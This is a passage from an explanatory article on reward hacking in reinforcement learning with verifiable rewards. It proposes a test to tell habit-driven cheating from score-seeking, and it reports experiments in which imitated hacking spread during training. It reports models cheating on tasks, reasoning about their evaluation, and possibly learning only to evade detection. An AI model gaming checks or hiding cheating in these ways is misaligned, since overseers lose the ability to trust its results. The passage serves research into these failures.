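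The small models in these experiments did sums and had no way to find out what the verifier accepted, so the experiments couldn't have produced a model that tries to pass the check by reasoning about it. GPT-5.6 Sol is more likely to be such a model, because it cheated in different ways on different tasks and METR saw it reason about the evaluation it was in. A general habit of looking for test files could also explain much of this behavior. There is no decisive evidence for either explanation in the strongest models.

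A test could distinguish them by changing what earns the score and telling the model about the change, without training it further. The user would also say clearly that they want the task done properly, so that an attempt to please the user wouldn't be mistaken for an attempt to raise the score.

| What the model reads | If it has learned habits | If it aims at the score |
|---|---|---|
| A new, pointless feature now earns full marks | Ignores the feature | Adds the feature at once |
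| The old shortcut no longer earns anything | Often still uses it | Stops using it |
| Nobody will score this task | Often still uses the old shortcut | Has no reason to use it |

Researchers would have to run the same test on the model as it was before reinforcement learning, because any change in response to the text might come from ordinary instruction following. The last row is also the least reliable, since a model that suspects it is being tested may not believe what it reads. METR raises a related worry that if future models cheat less, they may have learned only to avoid detection.

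### What imitation gets wrong instead

Imitation typically fails in a different way, by copying people's mistakes. Many people remember that leap years are divisible by 4 but forget the exception for centuries. A model trained to imitate their programs will omit the exception about as often as they do, and better tests won't help, because imitation doesn't use them. According to the supplement to DeepSeek's paper, errors in fine-tuning examples can carry over into the model.

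RLVR with the four tests would remove this mistake, because a program that checks only for divisibility by 4 gives the wrong answer for 1900. But it could reinforce the lookup program, which people seldom write and a model that imitated them would therefore seldom write. Errors learned from a flawed check are also harder to anticipate than errors learned from people. For example, a model can learn to answer a mathematics problem with a single bracket.

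Imitation and reinforcement learning differ less when the text to imitate comes from another model. In an experiment in *Checking the Checkers*, six models first imitated another model's solutions, 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. Two of the six began to hack the reward within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Of eight models that skipped the imitation step, two learned to hack during reinforcement learning, and their real performance levelled off. Keeping only the imitated solutions that actually solved the task removed the inherited hacking.
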